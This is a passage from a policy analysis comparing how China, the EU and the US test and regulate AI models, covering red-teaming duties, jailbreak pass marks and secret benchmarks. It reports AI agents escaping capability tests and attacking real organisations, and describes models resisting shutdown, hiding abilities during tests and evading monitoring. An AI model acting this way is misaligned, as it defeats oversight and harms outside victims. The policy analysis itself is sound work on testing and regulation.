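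The most serious objection is that reviewers may not be able to judge the argument. In the example, the evidence for several important claims is "expert assessment", so a reviewer would need to know enough about weapons, jailbreaks and criminal behaviour to question the experts. Clymer and colleagues call their quantitative model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A regulator with few specialists could check whether a model meets a fixed failure rate, but it might approve a bad safety case because it was well written.

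Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring independent measurements for the measurable parts of a case, such as the cost of finding a jailbreak, but they would still need qualified people to judge the rest. Anthropic wants reviewers of its own risk reports to have significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in the company, and incentives to be candid. It doesn't want teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. Reviewers who meet these criteria are probably scarce, because working for those companies is one of the main ways to get the testing experience.

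## China's numerical test standard

Safety cases need reviewers who can question an expert argument. China's government chose a simpler approach for chatbots and similar public services, specifying both how to test them and which results are acceptable. The rules are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. It took effect on November 1 of that year.

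### A recommended standard with official uses

The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring it. Its practical force comes from China's filing system, under which companies register generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use its tests.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier document, links testing to filing more clearly. It was issued by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which also oversees the 2025 standard. Companies had to run the tests when they filed a service and submit the results. They could test in-house or hire an outside agency, and senior managers had to sign any in-house report. A company that missed a requirement could still submit a report if it explained why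 it had missed it and how it planned to comply. The 2025 standard leaves out these reporting rules and rates each item as either compliant or non-compliant.

State institutes, universities and companies drafted the 2025 standard. The companies included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which all offer AI models or services. Their involvement probably made the test more practical, but it may also have kept the pass marks at levels they could meet.

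### How the test works

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power or promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers from services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information services.

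The company then writes at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of output the service offers, and updates them at least once a month. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose which risks the remaining 870 cover.

Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and people judge the model's answers. They also draw at least 1,000 for an automated check that uses keywords and classifiers. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of answers must be acceptable in each check.

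Two more sets of questions test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in one set and answer those in the other, some of which are about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every sensitive question.

| Check | Minimum questions written | Minimum questions tested | Pass mark | 95% margin of error at the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
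| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 1.9 points |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 1.9 points |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 2.5 points |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 2.5 points |

The 90% mark is in the main text of the standard. The sample sizes and the two refusal marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference", which makes them less binding. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before further processing. A model that barely passes may therefore produce unacceptable content in 10% of its answers, but users may see less of it if the service filters the output.

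### What the samples can show

To pass the main test, a service needs at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. If 88% of a service's answers are really acceptable, its chance of passing one check is about 3%. That chance rises to about 17% at a true share of 89%, 53% at exactly 90% and 99% at 92%.

These figures assume that each question is drawn independently and that the judges make no mistakes. The service must also pass the second check, which makes it harder for a weak service to pass by luck if the testers draw different questions, but adds much less if they reuse the same ones. The standard doesn't limit retests. A service at 88% that was tested 25 times, with newly drawn questions each time, would have about an even chance of passing a single check at least once.

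The choice of questions is a much bigger problem than luck. Each company writes its own, so two companies may both report 93% on completely different questions, and an easier set could raise a score by far more than two points. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't require the company to keep separate questions for the final test.

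A model can also reach the 90% mark despite a serious weakness in one area. Suppose a company writes 2,000 questions and includes the minimum of 20 for each of the seven violations of other people's rights. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 70 of these 140 questions. If the model failed all of them and passed everything else, it would score about 93% and pass the test. The refusal test might not reveal the problem, because it only has to cover the 17 risks in the first two groups. Separate pass marks for each group would fix this, but they would require more questions, since 70 answers give a much wider margin of error than 1,000.

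### Why China could set numbers

China could set a pass mark partly because the government had already decided which harms count. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* lists several of them, including pornography, hate speech, defamation, copyright infringement and criticism of the Communist Party's monopoly on power. Lawmakers in a country with stronger protections for political speech couldn't easily adopt the same list.

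Some of the 31 risks on the list are vague, such as "harming the national image" and "violation of business ethics", and the standard has each company write its own procedures for recognising all of them. Two companies might therefore label the same answer differently, even though the result looks precise.

The format also makes the results easy to count. Testers ask prepared questions and record the answers, so nobody has to specify an attacker's skill, budget or number of attempts. The standard requires companies to watch for adversarial attacks and malicious instructions in users' input, but assessors check this by looking at documents and logs, and don't have to attack the model. The test is therefore closer to a fixed benchmark than to red-teaming.

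The 90% mark applies to average content, which is easier to measure than the worst answer a determined attacker could get. Using an average is reasonable for much of what the standard covers, because one mildly prejudiced answer does little damage and a government worried about what millions of people read has good reason to care about typical answers.

### A 90% mark for weapons

The same pass mark would make little sense for questions about weapons. If all 1,000 questions asked for help with making a nerve agent, a model could answer 100 and still pass. An attacker with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 65% chance of getting an answer within ten attempts and a 90% chance within 22. Under the stricter 95% mark for refusals, the attacker would need only 45 attempts for the same 90% chance.

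Even if a regulator required a perfect score, a model with no failures in 1,000 questions could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%. For weapons, a more sensible standard would be that experts spend a minimum amount of effort without finding a successful jailbreak.

The 2025 standard doesn't list weapons assistance among its 31 risks. A company could include questions about weapons under endangering national security, endangering someone's health or other illegal content, but nothing specifically requires it to. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or copy itself. But it set no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage.

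### Evidence from practice

Little public evidence exists on how well companies follow the standard. In the introduction to its translation of *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET doubts that China can enforce the more stringent measures, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly. This is a brief comment rather than a study of inspections, and it seems more convincing for the rules on training data than for the 90% test. Checking that a company had permission to use all the personal information in a huge dataset is difficult, but one person could read 1,000 short answers in about two working days, at a minute each.

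Frequent updates could still weaken the test. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after "important" updates but doesn't define "important", so a company in a hurry could decide that its latest change was minor and skip the assessment.

The available independent tests mostly concern other risks. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published safety tests of models that write code. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. The same models could pass the content test because hacking isn't one of the 31 risks.

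Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, runs a separate monitor of frontier risks. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. These results concern dangers that the 90% mark wasn't designed to measure, and they don't show whether approved Chinese services meet it.

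Companies may have little reason to go beyond the required tests. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that China's leading developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Several people in those conversations said American restrictions on computing power were undermining safety work. That may be partly true, but a developer that mainly wants to comply will probably put less effort into risks that no mandatory test covers, whatever its computing budget.

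### Plans to cover frontier risks

On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced plans for broader AI rules. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that the country still has no single national AI law. The agency wants to speed up work on one and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 周's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (2026). It would review the rules periodically, change those that no longer fit, and encourage companies to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities.

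The announcement doesn't commit the government to testing for frontier risks. In 周's account, an official from the agency discussed job losses, discrimination, deepfakes, privacy and emotional dependence on AI, but gave no pass marks or deadlines and didn't mention weapons. 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that the same official referred to this year's AI safety incidents and called for countries to develop safety standards together. Life-cycle standards could include tests of dangerous capabilities, or they could extend the existing content rules to more stages of development.

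TC260 has been more specific about the dangers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that a Chinese standards roadmap showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In September 2026, the committee published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), which describes models that resist shutdown, hide their abilities during tests or break out of test environments to attack real systems. It warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable.

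The framework classifies risks and recommends countermeasures, but TC260 would still have to turn them into tests. It has started to prepare. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a new working group on AI safety held its first meeting on March 31, 2026, where its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". In May, the group discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

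China is likely to extend its test standards to agents first. TC260's plan for 2026 makes agent safety one of six priorities, and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight new standards for agents, including one on security testing. The report mainly deals with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, although it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy. Besides new questions, a test for agents would have to specify the agent's tools, the attacker's access and the containment. The 2025 standard could leave these out because it tests only answers.

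## The European Union's duty to test by the state of the art

The EU AI Act covers the dangers of frontier models, most of which China's standard omits, but it contains no test procedure and, unlike China's standard, no pass mark. Its *Article 55* requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developers must include adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming, and document it.

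The duty applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. New models have had to comply since August 2, 2025. Models released before then have until August 2, 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

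### Standardised or state of the art

Article 55 depends on protocols that hardly exist. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and six months later the participants in CSET's workshop acknowledged that red-teaming had no best practices.

Even with more protocols, it would be hard for a test to be both standardised and state of the art. HarmBench is about as close to a standard test as the field has, but developers have already trained models on it. OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red is much closer to the state of the art, but few others would have the resources to build one.

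This conflict is explicit in the EU's voluntary guide to complying with the Act, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The guide defines "best practice" as the methods that developers accept as the best available at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. By these definitions, a protocol that most developers have accepted is already behind the state of the art.

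The Code mostly avoids the problem by dropping the word "standardised". It requires state-of-the-art evaluations with reproducible results, and mentions technical standards only as one way to show that a result is reproducible.

### Who signed the Code

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

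A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey Article 55, but must convince the Commission that its own method of complying is adequate. Under Article 55, only a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) creates a presumption of compliance, so signing the Code doesn't. Martino Lena describes the Code as creating this presumption, but according to the Code's own text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

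### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

The chapter is more detailed than Article 55, but much of the detail consists of examples or depends on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate".

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale hacking; harmful manipulation | Any further systemic risks, and the scenarios for each risk |
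| Methods | Open-ended testing, and tests of safeguards under attack | Which attacks to use and how many to make |
| Attacker | Testers must get as much out of the model as the relevant criminals could | Who the relevant criminals are |
| Outside testers | Required, with two exceptions | Which qualified testers to use |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, and a safety margin | Where the levels lie and how large the margin is |
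| Reporting | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation | How to justify the decision to release |

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, including designing the test, running it and analysing the results. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 business days, and new launch candidates arrived with only six left. This doesn't prove a breach, because 20 days is an example and SecureBio had prepared some of its tests beforehand, but it suggests that outside testers may get less time than the Code's example allows.

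Testers must have "adequate" access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also receive the system prompt, past test results and enough computing power to repeat their runs. The Code requires a mix of technical and subject expertise and suggests qualifications such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work.

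Outside testers must not depend on the developer for money or management. A developer can do without them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which it shows partly with quick benchmarks. The newest frontier models should rarely qualify, because they usually score higher than their predecessors on tests of dangerous skills. A developer is also exempt if it searches early but can't find qualified testers, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption is sensible in a field with few testers, but a developer that offers testers unattractive terms could end up with no outside test.

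After release, developers must give independent researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. They generally can't delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than those of Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks.

The Code requires developers to write their own criteria for acceptable risk, explain why they are good enough, and stop if the model doesn't meet them. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaks, but the Code doesn't define "sufficiently". One developer could decide that a universal jailbreak should take at least 5 hours to find, another could decide on 50, and both could offer a justification.

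The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, receives the developer's full report when the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees. Developers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. For their most capable models, developers must usually update the report every six months. They must also update it if better evaluation methods or new evidence seriously undermine their reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

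### Harmonised standards and the Digital Omnibus

No harmonised standard for these models seems to exist yet. Article 55 allows developers to rely on the Code only until one appears, and in November 2026 Martino Lena still described enforcement as carried out through the Code.

The well-known delay in the AI Act's standards concerns high-risk AI systems, a category that consists of uses of AI, such as safety components in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this delay as one reason for amending the Act. But a standard for testing a medical device that contains AI wouldn't specify how OpenAI should red-team GPT-6.2.

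The Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, seems to have left Article 55's testing duties alone. Two months later, the Commission still described the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks in the same terms. But the Omnibus added a ban that affects red-teaming elsewhere. Companies may not sell AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to get round them. The recitals (the explanatory part of the regulation) allow red-teaming to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material, where national law permits it, since such testing could otherwise be illegal.

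### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* allows the AI Office to test a model to check compliance if the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult a board of national representatives, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A request for access must give the reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to comply.

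The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on August 10, covers the technical means of access, the choice of experts, the company's right to see the file and reply to preliminary findings, and time limits. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Such access would be better than most outside testers get. But the act governs access and fair procedure, so the experts would still have to choose their own attacks and decide when to stop.

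They would also need time and staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would help with access but require even more specialists.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first major test of these powers concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability tests and attacked real organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

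On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If that covers a model under test, Article 55 may not apply to what the model did. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), calls the Act product legislation and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission says the duties run "across the entire lifecycle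 of the model", starting with its main training run.

Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Developers do much of their red-teaming before release, so a broad exemption would also mean, oddly, that the Act required a dangerous test without regulating how safely they ran it. In the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic recognised that they should manage risks during development before release, though a voluntary code can't extend the law.

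The Commission's argument is strongest for models that the companies were selling or later sold. It is much weaker for the internal research model in one of Anthropic's incidents, if Anthropic never meant to release it. A court could reasonably treat these cases differently, although the distinction would matter little to the victims of an attack.

### One red-team report under these rules

Suppose a company has signed the Code and releases a powerful new model. Its report to the AI Office describes one outside red-team test, which covered hacking. A firm attacked the public version for eight business days with 1,000 prompts from published collections, and an automated judge found that 2% succeeded. The company considers anything under 5% acceptable. The report includes no sample answers and doesn't mention manipulation.

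A regulator could fault several things without any argument about the state of the art:

- Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four named risks, so the company had to analyse it.
- The company had to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from the hacking test.
- For hacking, it had to define levels of capability. A maximum success rate for attacks can't replace them.
- It had to compare the risk with safeguards in place with what the model could do at its best, which a test of the public version can't show.

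The eight days are harder to criticise. The company could reply that anyone can run 1,000 stored prompts in an afternoon, so its testers had plenty of time. The regulator would then have to argue that stored prompts were no longer the state of the art, and Nasr and colleagues' results with adaptive attacks would be good evidence. But the company could hire experts to argue that its test was suitable for this particular model, and the model might be off the market before the case ended.

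The 2% figure is also hard to interpret. The Code requires the company to describe how it ran and scored the test, but doesn't specifically require the number of attempts per goal or the judge's error rates. The AI Office could ask for both, and might find that the company never measured the error rates.

Suppose the company fixes all of this by giving independent testers 20 days, full access and permission to adapt their attacks, and they succeed 4% of the time. A regulator may think 4% is far too high for a model that can write working attacks, but the law sets no maximum success rate. The regulator can object that the company's justification is poor or its safety margin too small, but the company chose the 5% limit and knows far more about the model.

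The AI Office could then test the model itself. If its experts found a universal jailbreak in ten minutes, the company would struggle to justify calling the risk acceptable. The Commission could ask it to strengthen the safeguards, restrict sales or withdraw the model. But the jailbreak alone wouldn't prove that the company had tested badly, because competent testers also miss attacks. The Commission could therefore get the model fixed more easily than it could fine the company for its red-teaming.

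### Is the open wording worth it?

The best argument for the open wording is that it doesn't go out of date as quickly as a list of attacks. The EU adopted Article 55 before companies were selling agents that work for hours on their own, yet the duty covers those agents without an amendment. Open wording also lets the regulator draw on what developers know. A unit of 36 people could hardly have invented GPT-Red, but it can ask another large developer why it has nothing similar.

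It is hard to say what the duty requires. If the state of the art is whatever the richest company can afford, most developers will fall short. The Code allows simpler compliance for small companies and requires effort in proportion to the risk, which is fair but creates more room for dispute. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret, so the Commission may struggle to prove that a developer's testing fell short of them.

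Martino Lena mainly criticises the fact that developers are judged by criteria they wrote themselves. Her example is OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company released the model anyway, treating its good behaviour as the main safeguard. That may have been the right decision, but the Code doesn't specify how much loss of monitoring is too much. She wants the Code's next revision to include her proposed list of such decisions, so that the AI Office can compare developers and question the outliers.

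Breaches of simple duties are easier to prove. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Checking whether a report arrived doesn't take an expert, though the research exemption may cause trouble even in this case.

The Code could therefore set stricter reporting rules, for example by requiring developers to report the number of attempts per goal, without fixing the attacks. It could also describe the attacker more precisely, as it already does for model theft. Developers must protect their models from theft by, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The Code has no equivalent description for jailbreakers. Adding one wouldn't settle how much risk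 is acceptable, but it would prevent developers from assuming a weak attacker and then reporting that their safeguards had held.

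## Secret benchmarks and disclosure laws in the United States

The US Congress has not passed a testing requirement like the one in Article 55. The White House runs a voluntary review that uses a secret test to measure frontier models' hacking abilities. California and other states require developers to publish and follow their own safety procedures. An earlier federal plan was much closer to a public standard.

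### The 2023 order and its repeal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It described most of this work as done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, so tests in which nobody plays an adversary could also count as red-teaming.

The order gave the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their models' results in red-team tests based on those guidelines. Until the guidelines existed, developers had to report the results of any red-teaming for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

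The order set no pass mark, but reports based on the same guidelines would have been easier to compare. NIST published draft guidance on misuse, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. The order had lasted less than 15 months, too short to show whether the approach would have worked.

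NIST also had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed a new order on June 2, 2026, after a series of advances in AI hacking. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), never mentions red-teaming. It sets up a process with four steps:

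1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult White House officials and the federal cybersecurity agency, but the order doesn't list NIST among those to consult on this decision.
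3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". These partners get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The review's length was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

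The threshold determines which models the government may examine, not which ones are safe enough to release. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it sets no standard for how well a covered model must resist jailbreaks. The benchmark is a form of capability elicitation limited to hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent help with pathogens could stay below the threshold.

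The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. But developers may feel some pressure to take part, even though the process is voluntary. The same analysis mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, which gives companies a reason to cooperate.

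Thirty days may be short for a thorough investigation, but it is long compared with current release schedules. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after SecureBio received new launch candidates. Reviewing those candidates for the full 30 days would have delayed the release by at least 19 days, plus whatever time the trusted partners needed.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House announced in early August that it had met the deadline, but it didn't publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast something to everyone just because it is unclassified.

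Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended White House briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several offices would take part in the review, and the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release, not early checkpoints.

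The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release. A practical argument for this is that a government can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But this also makes testing before release more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or ban an account when something goes wrong, whereas users of an open model can remove its safeguards and the developer can do little about it.

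Several groups have tried to get the framework published. On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's account of the case, argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order's text doesn't support that claim, because it rules out any new approval requirement, but outsiders can't check how officials apply the order without seeing the framework.

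*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first responded to the lawsuit with 132 pages of records, almost all of them blacked out. The framework was still unreleased on October 6, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two senators had written to officials asking how much influence the industry had over it.

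### For and against a secret test

Keeping the benchmark's questions secret prevents developers from training models on them, as they have done with public test sets such as HarmBench. A realistic hacking benchmark may also contain working attacks on software that people still use, and publishing it could show foreign governments which attacks the NSA finds difficult. Keeping the threshold secret also helps, because a developer that knew it could adjust a model to score just below it.

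Secrecy also depends on who runs the model, because a developer that hosts it could record the test questions. The high-security environments that Axios describes would prevent this if the government ran the models there itself.

The main drawback of a secret benchmark is that outsiders can't check whether it is any good. If a law covered models that solved at least 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, but setup mistakes made 45 of the tasks impossible, no model could ever be covered. This example is invented but plausible, since an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be exploited in the intended way.

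The developers might not expose such a mistake either. The order lets the government share its assessments with them "as appropriate", so a company could object if its model scored suspiciously high, but it would have much less reason to object if the score was too low. Private feedback is therefore more likely to correct errors that hurt developers than errors that put the public at risk.

Developers also can't plan for a threshold they don't know. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises them to prepare for the benchmark and consider whether to leave time for a 30-day review. The order reduces this problem by letting them ask about a model during development. That helps the largest companies most, because they already talk to the officials involved. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from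 the August briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Many of their models are too weak to be covered, so they may lose little for now, but a new company catching up with the leaders could be delayed by months.

On September 9, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to Trump asking the government to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the review (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026). They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. In a separate statement, *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the review to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

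The critics are right about the framework, but their arguments don't justify publishing the benchmark's questions. Examiners routinely publish the syllabus and the marking rules but keep the next exam paper secret. The government could likewise publish the number of tasks, the tools and attempts each model gets, the scoring method and the share of tasks that a human expert has solved. It could also publish scores for a few older models, which researchers could compare with their own tests to spot possible errors. None of this would give an attacker a working exploit or let a developer train on the answers.

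Even a well-made secret test needs somebody to check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside experts can catch mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

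This would be an improvement, because a second team could find broken tasks and scoring errors without publishing anything. But the centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work, so the assessors might be reluctant to say that the benchmark was poor. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since outsiders can't currently tell why one hospital network or bank would get early access to a model and another wouldn't.

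### The federal testing centre

The government has a civilian body for testing AI models, but it is small and somewhat disorganized. The Biden administration created it within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows Trump's instruction that agencies use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

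An Associated Press report of November 8, carried by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The report also says that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test reports.

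Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The arrangement would be less worrying if the centre still published its results, because outsiders could then look for signs of interference. With publication stopped and no permanent director to defend the staff, outsiders would have to rely on leaks.

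On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord in which the companies promised to supervise themselves through four voluntary steps. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies will set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

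An outside auditor could find that a company had skipped its own tests. But the accord, as reported, doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should delay a release, so an auditor may only confirm that a company followed a weak procedure. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". California had already made part of this compulsory.

### California's law and its imitators

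California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm, as Lawfare explains. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it was too broad and did not match the pace of the technology, and convened a group of experts. The group's study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

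The result was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. As enacted, its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far it involved outside evaluators. The law doesn't prescribe a red-team test, a number of attempts or a pass mark.

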